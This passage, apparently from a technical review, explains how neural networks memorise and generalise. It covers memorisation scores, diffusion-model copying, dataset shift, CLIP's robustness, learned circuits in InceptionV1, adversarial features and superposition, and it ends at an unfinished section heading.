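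The lookup table gets every training image right. If an image were missing from the training set, the lookup table would get it right with probability 0.1, so each image has a memorisation score of 0.9. Its generalisation gap is also 90 percentage points. Feldman shows that the average memorisation score equals the generalisation gap when both are averaged over random training sets. For the small Inception network in the table, this gives an average score of about 0.14 with true labels and 0.90 with random ones. So even the network that generalises memorises some of its training set.

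Feldman argues that a good method has to memorise some training examples. A class such as "bird" consists of many groups, such as a particular species seen from a particular angle. A few of these groups are common and many are rare, so a large training set will contain just one example from some of them. If such a group makes up about one in n of all images, where n is the size of the training set, new images from it will appear often enough that memorising the one example improves accuracy. If the example is an outlier that will never recur, memorising it doesn't help. A single example is not enough to distinguish these cases, so the best policy is to memorise both kinds. The same reasoning justifies memorising some wrong labels, because the label on an unusual image is still more likely to be right than wrong.

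In one calculation, Feldman assumes 50,000 groups whose frequencies are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and a training set of 50,000 examples. About 17% of the examples are the only ones from their group, and a method that fits them badly has an error about seven percentage points above the lowest possible. Feldman also assumes that a method cannot do well on a group without a training example from it. Where features learned from common groups also work for rare ones, memorising helps less.

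Measuring the scores directly would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, instead trained 2,000 copies of ResNet-50, each on a random 70% of ImageNet. About 1,400 of the networks had seen any given image and 600 had not, so the same runs gave estimates for every image. About 32% of the training images scored 0.3 or more. Removing them all lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by about 2.6. Many of the high-scoring images were mislabelled or ambiguous, yet as a group they contributed slightly more to test accuracy than random images did.

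The evidence from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, is more direct. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs in which a memorised training image raised accuracy on one test image by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,015 such pairs, involving 888 test images, most of which depended on a single training image. Removing the training images in these pairs cut accuracy on the 888 test images from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounted for nearly all of the fall in overall accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. The strongest pairs were mostly near-duplicates, but more than 80% of the pairs were weaker, and these were typically similar-looking pictures from different sets of photographs.

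When Feldman and Zhang retrained whole networks on subsets of the data, 18,099 training images had memorisation scores above 0.25. Only 38 did when they kept the features of a fully trained network and retrained just its last layer. Most of the memorising must therefore happen in the layers that compute the features, not in the last layer.

Limiting memorisation can reduce accuracy. Training methods that protect privacy limit how much any one example can affect the network, and Feldman cites results in which they lowered accuracy on photographs of house numbers from 92.8% to 82.7%. The noise these methods add also makes learning harder in general, so the limit on memorisation may not account for the whole drop. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the argument by suggesting that networks can combine memorised rare examples to handle new combinations.

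### How much language models memorise

A language model that reproduces a sentence from its training data has not necessarily memorised it. A model asked for 2 to the power of 100 may give the same answer as a training page because it can do the calculation. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) separates memorising from generalising by measuring information in bits. If a model gives a text the probability p, a standard compression method can store the text in about −log₂ p bits. The paper compares the trained model with a reference model that stands for general knowledge of the language. If a text takes 200 bits with the reference model and 150 with the trained model, the trained model has memorised 50 bits. If the text takes more bits with the trained model than with the reference model, the trained model counts as having memorised none.

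To measure how much a model can store, researchers trained transformers on random strings, which contain nothing general to learn. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each string 704. As the number of strings grew, the amount of information each model stored reached a limit. A model with 6.86 million weights stored at most about 25 million bits, the equivalent of 35,700 strings. On average, the models stored 3.5 bits per weight when each weight took up 16 bits of memory, and 3.8 bits when it took up 32.

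These figures depend on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the same approach on random labels and got about 0.8 bits per weight for its family of small transformers. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) studied the small sets of extra weights that engineers often add to a finished language model, and found at least 2 bits per added weight for one model. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports an earlier estimate, based on artificial facts, that was also about 2 bits per weight.

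When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised more as the dataset grew, until it held more information than they could store. Beyond that point, they memorised less and performed better on new text. With enough training data, they completed passages from the training set no more often than passages they had never seen, so generalisation could account for all the passages they completed.

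Large language models are far beyond this point. At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights could store about 29 billion bits. If it were trained on 15 trillion tokens, that would be one bit for every 520 tokens. It could not have memorised most of its data, but it could still have memorised particular passages word for word.

Morris and colleagues mention the theory that a model starts to generalise when it runs out of room and has to share information between examples. This may partly explain why language models generalise, but it cannot explain why the image classifiers do. The small Inception network fitted all 50,000 random labels, so it had room to memorise them, yet it still generalised when trained on the true labels.

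### When image generators start to copy

A diffusion model is a network that generates images by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps. During training, software adds random noise to pictures and the network learns to predict that noise. A model with the lowest possible training loss would turn noise back into its training pictures. Marion and Wu (2026) point out in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* that a classifier can fit every training label and still do well on new photographs, but a diffusion model that has fully memorised its training set produces only copies.

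Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained such models on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale pictures of faces. They counted a generated face as a copy if its distance from the nearest training picture was less than a third of its distance from the second nearest. In a model with four million weights, picture quality stopped improving after about 100,000 training steps, however many training pictures there were. Copying began after about 300 steps per training picture, or 300,000 steps for 1,000 pictures and 9 million for 30,000. If training stops between these two points, the model produces new faces of good quality, even if it has enough weights to memorise the whole set.

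A larger training set delays copying even when the model sees each picture just as often. Bonnaire and colleagues used every picture at every step, and the delay still grew in proportion to the number of pictures. They suggest that networks learn smooth functions before irregular ones, and that reproducing individual pictures takes a very irregular function. They also derived the two separate times mathematically for a simplified network whose first layer is random and fixed.

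Marion and Wu found the same proportional delay on CIFAR-10. Models with more weights started to copy sooner but also produced better pictures before that point, so a simple ratio of weights to data does not predict both effects. Marion and Wu consider it largely settled that big diffusion models avoid memorising because training stops first, and think the open question is what the models learn before then.

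That answer is about whole datasets, but image generators such as Stable Diffusion do reproduce some of their training pictures. In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) studied which training examples are copied first. They trained diffusion models on 20,000 different artificial strings, built from smaller parts by fixed rules. The models copied strings made of common parts before strings with rare parts. Before they copied whole strings, they produced the common parts too often.

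This looks like the opposite of what Feldman and Zhang found because the two studies measure different things. A classifier's memorisation score for an image is high when the label can't be predicted from the other training examples, so unusual images tend to score higher. A generator copies an example once it can reproduce every part of it, and it learns common parts sooner.

Memorisation and generalisation can therefore vary from one example to another within the same network, which is why *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) treats them as local properties. It makes more sense to ask how much a network does of each, and why. Changing the labels shifted the balance in the classifiers, and training for longer shifted it in the diffusion models. It is harder to explain why gradient descent learns the pattern, when there is one, in a network large enough to store every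 label separately.

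## What counts as an unseen image

An image that was not in the training set may differ from the training images slightly or greatly. It may be a second copy of a training photograph, a new photograph from the same website, or a pencil drawing. A network that handles one of these may fail on another, so anyone claiming that a network generalises needs to say which images they mean.

### Near-duplicates in test sets

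CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from a collection of about 80 million small pictures gathered automatically with image search engines. Many pictures appear on the web more than once, so some ended up in both the training set and the test set. To look for these duplicates, Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, trained a small convolutional network, used its activations to find the closest training image to each test image, and inspected the pairs by eye. They counted two pictures as duplicates if they were identical, came from the same shot with different colours or cropping, or were so alike that the difference showed only at a second glance. By this standard, 286 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images had a duplicate in the training set, as did 891 of the 10,000 for CIFAR-100.

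A ResNet with 110 layers made no mistakes on the CIFAR-10 duplicates and got 2.9% of the CIFAR-100 duplicates wrong. On the full test sets, its error rates were 5.3% and 26.1%. Barz and Denzler then replaced the duplicates with new images from the same source. Across six architectures, the average error rose by 0.41 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 on CIFAR-100, and the ranking of the architectures hardly changed.

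Duplicates therefore made the networks look slightly better than they were, but cannot account for most of the networks' success. Even if the ResNet had recalled all 286 CIFAR-10 duplicates, they would make up fewer than 3 of the roughly 95 percentage points it scored. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) reports that near-duplicates barely affected the results of networks trained on far larger collections.

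### New photographs from the same source

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues repeated the procedure that had produced ImageNet's validation images. They searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for pictures uploaded in a similar period and paid online workers to pick out those that showed each class. The resulting test set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 images, and every network they tried did worse on it than on the original validation images.

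| Network | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% |
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9% | 72.2% |

The ranking of the networks stayed almost the same. A network's new accuracy was close to 1.11 times its old accuracy minus 20.2 percentage points. For a ResNet-50 that classifies 76.13% of the original images correctly, this formula gives about 64%.

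The newest networks lost slightly less accuracy on fresh images than the older ones did. They should have lost the most if researchers, who had been comparing designs on the same validation images for almost ten years, had picked designs that happened to suit those images. Chance could not explain the drop either, since with 10,000 images it accounts for a difference of only about one percentage point.

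Recht and colleagues suspected that the new images were harder. They measured each image's selection frequency, the share of workers who picked it as an example of its class, and chose new images whose frequencies matched those of the originals. Average accuracy on these was 11.8 percentage points lower than on the original images. When they chose the images with the highest selection frequencies, it was 2.1 points higher than on the originals. Both new sets contained correctly labelled Flickr photographs.

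In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found that the matching was biased because only about ten workers had judged each image, which made the selection frequencies noisy. Some of the less clear Flickr photographs got high scores by luck. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping fair coins ten times and keeping those that land heads every time. Their record matches that of coins rigged to always land heads, but they will land heads only half the time from then on. When 40 workers judged each image, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. After correcting for the bias, about 3.6 percentage points of the 11.7-point accuracy drop remained unexplained, give or take 1.5.

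Most of the drop therefore came from the pictures being harder, not from their being new. A distribution shift is a systematic difference between the data a network was trained on and the data it is used on. In ImageNetV2, such a shift lowered the networks' accuracy by about eight percentage points, even though careful researchers had tried to prevent it.

### New viewpoints and styles

Some test sets are deliberately unlike the training images. ObjectNet shows everyday objects from unusual angles, in unusual positions and against varied backgrounds. ImageNet-Sketch consists of drawings of ImageNet's classes. Networks trained only on ImageNet did badly on the drawings. Those that classified about 68% of ImageNet's validation photographs correctly got only about 14% of the sketches right.

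CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned to match images with their captions, using 400 million pairs from the web. It classifies a picture by choosing the class whose written description fits best. It scored 63.4% on ImageNet's photographs, 42.3% on the sketches and 44.1% on ObjectNet. It was slightly worse than those ImageNet networks on ordinary photographs but recognised three times as many sketches.

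A drawing is a new kind of image for a network trained on ImageNet, which contains few drawings. CLIP's training images came from the web, where drawings are common, so they probably included many. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) searched for copies of test sketches in LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images that other researchers have used to train versions of CLIP. They found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the sketches in LAION, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. A version of CLIP trained on LAION images recognised up to 69% of the duplicated sketches but only 35% of those with no close counterpart.

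They then removed the 8.3 million training images, out of about 201 million, that were closer to a test sketch than anything in ImageNet was. After they retrained CLIP from scratch, its accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%, still about 30 percentage points above that of networks trained on ImageNet. Copies and close matches therefore explained only a small part of CLIP's lead. For ObjectNet, the same procedure removed 266,000 images and made almost no difference.

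However, the procedure removed a drawing of a dog only if it closely resembled a test image, so millions of other drawings stayed in the training set. A follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), looked at whole styles instead. The researchers labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand and used most of them to train classifiers that separate natural photographs from renditions such as drawings, paintings and clip art. At least 7.9% of the LAION images they examined, about 16 million, were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet. About 12 million renditions remained in the training set from which the 2023 study had removed close matches to six test sets.

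When they trained CLIP on 57 million natural photographs alone, it did noticeably worse on renditions. They concluded that much of CLIP's apparent ability to handle new styles came from having trained on those styles. The two studies are compatible, because CLIP could recognise a drawing unlike any in its training set but relied on having seen other drawings.

Training on a variety of styles can also help a model with a style missing from the training set. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) describes versions of CLIP trained on controlled mixtures of images. Versions trained on several other styles did better on the left-out style than versions trained almost entirely on photographs.

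The contribution of the captions is less clear. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compares models trained on large datasets and reports that 14 of the 15 most accurate on shifted images were trained on images and text together. The best of these scored 87%, compared with 79% for the best model trained on images without labels or captions. The study suggests that language helps, but the result could also reflect which styles each model had seen. Earlier work cited by Mayilvahanan and colleagues attributed CLIP's robustness to its training images, not its captions.

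### Distortions that are rare on the web

ImageNet-C, a long-standing test, adds blur, noise and similar damage to ImageNet's pictures. Web images already contain such damage, so ImageNet-C no longer tests how a web-trained model handles something new. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduces six stranger distortions, including one that rebuilds a picture as a mosaic of smaller pictures, one that covers it with patches from other images, and one that changes the brightness in a checkerboard pattern. The models classified each picture into one of 16 broad classes, such as "bird" and "chair".

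One large vision transformer trained on web images scored 99.8% on the undistorted pictures. Its accuracy fell to 88.2% with the checkerboard, 45.2% with the mosaic and 24.6% with the patches. After extra training on distorted pictures, it reached 97.8%, 80.6% and 67.4% respectively. The distorted pictures therefore held enough information to identify many more of the objects, but the model had not learned to use it before the extra training.

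The task was also hard for people. In a laboratory experiment with 19 participants, the best models matched or beat the best person on most distortions. People did better than every model on the strongest version of the distortion that cuts pictures into bent vertical lines. A few years earlier, people had far outperformed networks on distorted images.

However, models and people made mistakes on different pictures. Li, Klein and colleagues measured how closely the models' errors matched people's, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They found scores from 0 to 0.4, and think the models very likely used background pixels as well as the objects.

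Models can also do poorly on real photographs. *OODBench* (2026) tests ten leading models that take both images and text, using a scoring model to pick out photographs that are unusual for their class. On a set of driving scenes, all ten did significantly worse on the hardest of these photographs than on ordinary ones.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a rule that works on the training data because of how people collected it, but fails elsewhere. If nearly all the cows in a training set stand on grass, a network can lower its loss by learning that green ground means "cow". Held-out pictures from the same collection also show cows on grass, so test error does not reveal the problem. Researchers detect shortcuts with test sets that break such links, for instance by changing the background or style, as *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) describes.

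For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), John Zech and colleagues trained a convolutional network on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in about 34% of the X-rays from one system and about 1% of those from the other. Networks could tell which system an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time, so they could make a good first guess at the diagnosis from the source alone.

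On held-out X-rays from the same two systems, the network gave a patient with pneumonia a higher score than a patient without it in 93% of pairs. At a third hospital, this fell to 82%. To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the drop, Zech and colleagues varied that difference in the training data. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well at the third hospital as at the original two. When pneumonia was ten times as common at one source, the network did better at the original hospitals but not at the third.

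### Easy questions about new pictures

The leading models of late 2026 can name what a picture shows and also answer questions about it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 of them on 544 new questions, some with pictures, that most people find easy. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in groups of four close variants.

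The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, their average fell to 85.8%. Visual perception errors made up 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with questions about text and symbols.

Kelly and colleagues built the groups from questions that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries, so the results probably overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general. They still show that a model can answer a question about one picture correctly and then fail on a close variant. Coffee mugs are familiar to these models, so the failures do not fit neatly on a scale from copies to new styles.

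### Interpolation and extrapolation

Some researchers use geometry to define what is new. They say that a network interpolates when a new example lies among its training examples and extrapolates when the example lies beyond them. ("Interpolate" also has a separate meaning, which is to fit the training data exactly.) Critics have long argued that neural networks interpolate well and extrapolate badly.

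One way to make this precise is to use the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the training points. Suppose pictures have only two pixels and the training set consists of (0, 0), (100, 0) and (0, 100). The hull is the triangle with these corners. The new picture (30, 30) is inside, because it is 40% of the first picture plus 30% of each of the others. The picture (60, 60) is outside, although both its pixel values are within the training set's range.

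A point is outside the hull if some weighted sum of its pixels is higher than the same sum for every training picture. For example, the pixels of (60, 60) add up to 120, and no training picture's total exceeds 100. An image with 150,528 numbers allows far more weighted sums, so a new image is almost certain to have a higher value than every training picture on at least one of them.

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. When d is large, it takes roughly 2^(d/2)/d training points before a new point is likely to fall inside their convex hull. That is about 1.3 million points for 52 dimensions, close to the size of ImageNet, and about 11 trillion for 100 dimensions.

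They found the same pattern in real data. Using 10 of the 512 features of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, 90% of ImageNet test images fell inside the hull of the training images. With 20 features it was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%.

The result shows that networks do well on ordinary test images even though nearly all of those images are outside the hull, so generalisation does not stop at the hull's edge. It does not show that networks do well on every image outside the hull. In so many dimensions, both a slightly brightened copy of a training photograph and a sketch can be outside it. Both count as extrapolation, yet networks classified near-duplicates easily and sketches poorly.

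Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that the dimensions had to be counted differently. One number, the angle, is enough to locate a point on a quarter circle, and the midpoint's angle lies between those of the two ends. With two coordinates, however, the midpoint is off the straight line that joins the ends, so it is outside their hull. Images may likewise vary in only a few ways that matter, along a curved surface in a space with many dimensions.

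To test this, he trained small networks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, then trained a second network to compress the 128 activations of the last hidden layer into a few numbers and rebuild them. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to preserve the original accuracy. In these compressed spaces, the vast majority of test images were inside the convex hull of the training images. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) concludes that both sides are probably right, because most predictions are close to interpolation along the curved surface but count as extrapolation under the convex-hull definition.

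Bonnasse-Gahot also found that when he compressed the activations into 16 numbers, about half of the test images were outside the hull. Whether an image was inside or outside did little to predict whether the network would classify it correctly. The distance to the nearest training image was a better predictor, and correctly classified images tended to be closer. But he measured this distance in a space that training had created. Two photographs of cats can differ in nearly every pixel, and the network has to compute something they share before it can place them close together.

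## How learned features let a network recognise a new image

Photographs of cars usually show wheels below windows. A network that can locate wheels and windows from the pixels can treat a new car much like the cars in its training set. Researchers have traced such computations most closely in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014. Like ResNet-50, it sorts photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Google Research's *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* describes the network as having about ten stages with hundreds of neurons each.

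*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature as a number that the network computes from its input. This is often the activation of one neuron, but it can also be a weighted sum of the activations of several neurons in the same layer, called a direction. If two neurons have activations of 2 and 1, the direction with weights 0.6 and 0.8 has the value 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. Most of the circuits studied in the paper have fewer than a dozen features.

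### From edges to a car

Most neurons in the first layer of InceptionV1 respond either to an edge at a particular angle or to a contrast between two colours. The next layers combine edges into lines and short curves. A slightly later layer, mixed3b, contains neurons that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each of these curve detectors responds to one orientation, and together they cover all orientations.

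The network builds later curve detectors from earlier ones, connecting each pair through a 5 by 5 grid of weights, one for each position. When the two detectors have the same orientation, the large positive weights lie along an arc, and the weights around the arc are zero or slightly negative. The later neuron therefore becomes active when short pieces of curve line up along that arc. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights all along the arc, so a curve that bends the other way lowers the later neuron's total input. Later detectors with other orientations have the same pattern of weights, rotated to match.

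Later layers use the curve detectors to build detectors for circles, spirals and curved surfaces. One neuron in a layer called mixed4c responds to cars, and it has positive weights for windows in the upper part of the area it covers and for wheels in the lower part. *Zoom In* describes the curve and car circuits separately and does not trace every link between them, but a wheel detector could easily use the circle detectors.

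Suppose the car neuron adds the activation for windows at the top to the activation for wheels at the bottom and has a bias of −1.2. In this made-up example, a photograph of a car gives 0.9 for windows and 0.8 for wheels, so the neuron's activation is 0.5. A bicycle gives 0.8 for wheels and nothing for windows, so the total is −0.4, which ReLU turns into zero. A house with windows and no wheels also produces an activation of zero.

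A car whose body is unlike any in the training set can still produce outputs of about 0.9 and 0.8 from the wheel and window detectors, so the layers after the car neuron receive nearly the same number as they would for a familiar car. If the training photographs contain ten styles of wheel and ten shapes of window, ten cars are enough to show every style and shape once, and the two detectors will then respond to all 100 combinations. A nearest-neighbour classifier lacks this advantage because it compares whole pictures.

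Sharing features between classes also helps the network recognise new images. Every class with curved outlines affects the weights of the curve detectors during training, so photographs of plates and balls can help the network recognise wheels. For a class with few training images, the network can rely largely on features it learned from other classes.

The network also handles different viewpoints. ImageNet includes more than a hundred breeds of dog, and InceptionV1 has many neurons for parts of dogs. Olah and colleagues found one pathway for dog heads that face left and a mirror-image pathway for heads that face right. Over three layers, each pathway inhibits the other. The network then combines them in neurons that respond to a head facing either way. Within each pathway, the neurons for a head with a neck respond only when the head is on the correct side of the neck. This surprised Olah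 and colleagues, because the network could have simply responded to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout.

### Testing whether a feature is real and whether the network uses it

A neuron that seems to respond to curves might instead respond to something that often appears alongside them. Even a true curve detector might have little effect on the network's answers. Researchers need different experiments to rule out each possibility.

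Feature visualisation deals with the first. It starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels, rather than the weights, to raise one neuron's activation. Features appear in the final picture because they made the neuron more active. For the curve detectors, the method reliably produced curves. Olah and colleagues also checked which ImageNet photographs activated these neurons most, and tested the neurons on artificial curves of many sizes and angles. When they gradually rotated a photograph, one detector's activation fell as the next detector's in the family rose.

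A longer article, *Curve Detectors*, concludes that these neurons have no meaningful second function. They respond weakly to edges and angles, but this follows from how the network detects curves. Experiments like these cannot rule out a second function that the neurons rarely perform.

Ablation tests whether a network uses a feature. Researchers set the activation of the neuron that detects the feature to zero and see how the output changes. *What One Neuron Knows* describes an experiment on a network that recognised scenes. When the neurons for snow, mountains, trees and houses were set to zero, the network could no longer recognise ski resorts. Changing those neurons' activations in a different way made it label a ski resort as a bedroom.

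DeepMind (2018) deleted neurons singly and in groups, and found that neurons with a clear meaning were no more important to a network's accuracy than neurons whose activity was hard to interpret. A list of the neurons researchers understand could therefore leave out much of what the network does. In the same experiments, networks that classified new images correctly withstood the deletions better than networks that could classify only images they had already seen.

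The most demanding test of whether researchers understand a circuit is to build a replacement by hand. Olah and colleagues report setting every weight in a curve-detecting circuit themselves, using only their understanding of how the trained circuit works. The resulting neurons behaved much like the originals. For one small part of InceptionV1, this passes the test of understanding that Lillicrap and Kording proposed. However, the trained circuit also contains many smaller weights that Olah and colleagues cannot explain, and detecting a curve is much simpler than recognising a cat.

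### Texture, patches and shape

A network with curve detectors may still rely more on texture than on shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2019) describes tests with pictures whose shape and texture suggest different classes, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the share that matched the shape was about 96% for people, 31% for InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) and 22% for ResNet-50.

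They then trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class. Its share of shape answers rose to about 81%. The architecture can therefore use shape, but training on ordinary photographs does little to make the network rely on it when texture works as well.

Brendel and Bethge (2019) tested how well a network can classify images from small patches rather than whole objects. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, they altered ResNet-50 so that each activation in its last grid depended only on a patch of 33 by 33 pixels, about 2% of the picture. The network computed class scores for each patch separately and averaged them, ignoring the patches' positions. The correct class was among the five highest scores for 87.6% of ImageNet's validation images,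 compared with about 93% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

So a network can do well on ImageNet without checking that the wheels are below the windows. Ordinary networks may still use the arrangement of parts, and the dog-head circuit is evidence that InceptionV1 sometimes does. But Brendel and Bethge also found that standard networks such as VGG-16 made errors similar to those of their patch-based network and were affected by similar parts of the picture.

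*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) challenged the texture result. A picture of a cat with elephant skin shows whether a network follows shape or texture when they conflict, but in most photographs they agree. A network that follows texture in the conflict might still need shape to classify ordinary pictures. Burgert and colleagues instead suppressed shape, texture or colour separately and measured how much accuracy people and networks lost.

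By this measure, convolutional networks relied mainly on local shape, meaning the form of small parts rather than the outline of the whole object. Newer training methods and architectures reduced this reliance considerably. Networks for medical images relied more on colour, and those for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture.

Wheels and windows are local shapes, so these findings fit the account of the car neuron fairly well. Even the patch-based network could use a wheel small enough to fit inside a patch. It is less certain how much networks gain from combining parts in the right arrangement. *Zoom In* shows that they can do this, but one or two circuits are too few to show how often the arrangement determines the answer.

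### Patterns that people cannot see

An adversarial example is an image altered, usually too slightly for people to notice, so that a network misclassifies it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the alterations often change patterns that do help to predict the class, including on new images. Many researchers had regarded such errors as malfunctions caused by meaningless noise.

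Their definitions are simplest for a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f, adjusted so that its average value is zero, is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

Here x is an image and E is the average over images. The feature is robustly useful if this still holds after the most damaging small change, δ, to each image:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

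Suppose a feature averages 0.3 on cats and −0.3 on dogs, which makes it useful for telling them apart. Suppose also that a change too small to see can shift the feature by 0.5 in either direction. Such changes can lower the cat average to 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 and raise the dog average to 0.2. Both averages then have the wrong sign, so the feature is not robustly useful. Ilyas and colleagues call such a feature non-robust.

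To test whether non-robust features help with new images, they built a training set in which these were the only features that agreed with the labels:

1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image, they picked a target class. In one version they picked it at random, and in the other they always took the next class in the list, so that every frog got the target "horse".
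3. They kept the network's weights fixed and used gradient descent on the pixels to make the network classify the image as the target. They limited the total change to a distance of 0.5, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, that is about 2 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.
4. They labelled the altered image with the target class. To a person it was still a picture of a frog, now with the wrong label.
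5. They trained a new network from scratch on the altered images alone, then tested it on the original test images with their correct labels.

They repeated the experiment on a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes. The table gives the accuracy on unaltered test images.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
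| Altered images, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

To a person, almost every label in the training sets with altered images looks wrong. The random targets were as unrelated to what the pictures visibly showed as the random labels used by Zhang and colleagues, whose networks did no better than chance on new images. The new network must have learned from the alterations, and the patterns it found there also occur in ordinary photographs of the same classes.

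The result is even harder to dismiss in the version with the next class as target. Visible features were paired with the wrong label throughout training, so a network that relied on them would learn to call frogs horses and would misclassify nearly every test image. The new network classified 43.7% of them correctly.

The alterations might have contained faint traces of visible features. Gabriel Goh examined this in a published comment and found some leakage of these features in the version with random targets but very little in the other, so leakage cannot account for the main result.

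In the reverse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues used a network trained to resist adversarial changes to remove most of the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. A new network trained on the resulting images in the ordinary way did well on normal test images and was fairly resistant to small changes.

A feature can therefore help a network generalise even if people can't interpret it. Wheels and windows are both useful to the network and recognisable to people, but an explanation in terms of such visible parts may be correct and still miss some of the reasons why a network is accurate on new photographs. The experiment shows that a network can reach fairly high accuracy with non-robust features, but not how much of the original network's 95.3% came from them.

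This also makes single neurons harder to interpret. The photographs that activate a neuron most strongly may all show wheels, yet an invisible change to an image may also raise its activation. Adversarial changes affect the network's output through its neurons, including, in some cases, the ones that look easy to interpret.

### Neurons with several meanings

Some neurons in InceptionV1 are harder to interpret than the curve detectors. Neuron 4e:55 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues concluded that these had nothing relevant in common, because feature visualisation produced whiskers, furry legs and shiny car parts rather than a shared shape. They call a neuron that responds to several unrelated things polysemantic. Such neurons make circuits hard to interpret because, if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single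 weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships.

A second example suggested a reason for this. The car neuron in mixed4c seemed to respond only to cars, but the next layer spread the car signal over several neurons that mainly seemed to detect dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it lets a network store more features than it has neurons.

Suppose a layer has four neurons and each feature switches on two of them. Four neurons form six pairs, so the layer can represent six features, and each neuron takes part in three of them. A car switches on neurons 1 and 2, a dog 2 and 3, and a cat 1 and 4. A neuron in the next layer can detect cars by adding the activations of neurons 1 and 2, subtracting 1 and applying ReLU. A car alone gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. A dog alone gives 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, and a cat alone also gives 0. But if a dog and a cat appear together,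 all four neurons are on and the car detector outputs 1, although there is no car.

Features can share neurons when they rarely occur together, which is why Olah and colleagues thought that cars and dogs could do so. Sharing could let a large layer represent far more features than it has neurons. In a space with n dimensions, only n directions can be at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n.

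Polysemantic neurons can also arise in other ways. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* describes several, including the case in which a layer has enough neurons for all its features, but the features do not line up with individual neurons. For example, if two neurons represent "car" as their sum and "dog" as their difference, both neurons respond to both cars and dogs. Dreyer (2024), in *PURE*, hypothesises that a neuron is polysemantic because several circuits pass through it, and separates its meanings by tracing which earlier neurons caused each activation.

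Researchers developed the sparse autoencoder for networks in superposition. It is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations by combining a few directions from a long list, and each direction is a candidate feature. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied the method to early layers of the network and found additional curve detectors that filled gaps between the known orientations. The method also split some polysemantic neurons into parts with clearer meanings.

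### Cammarata's rereading of the evidence

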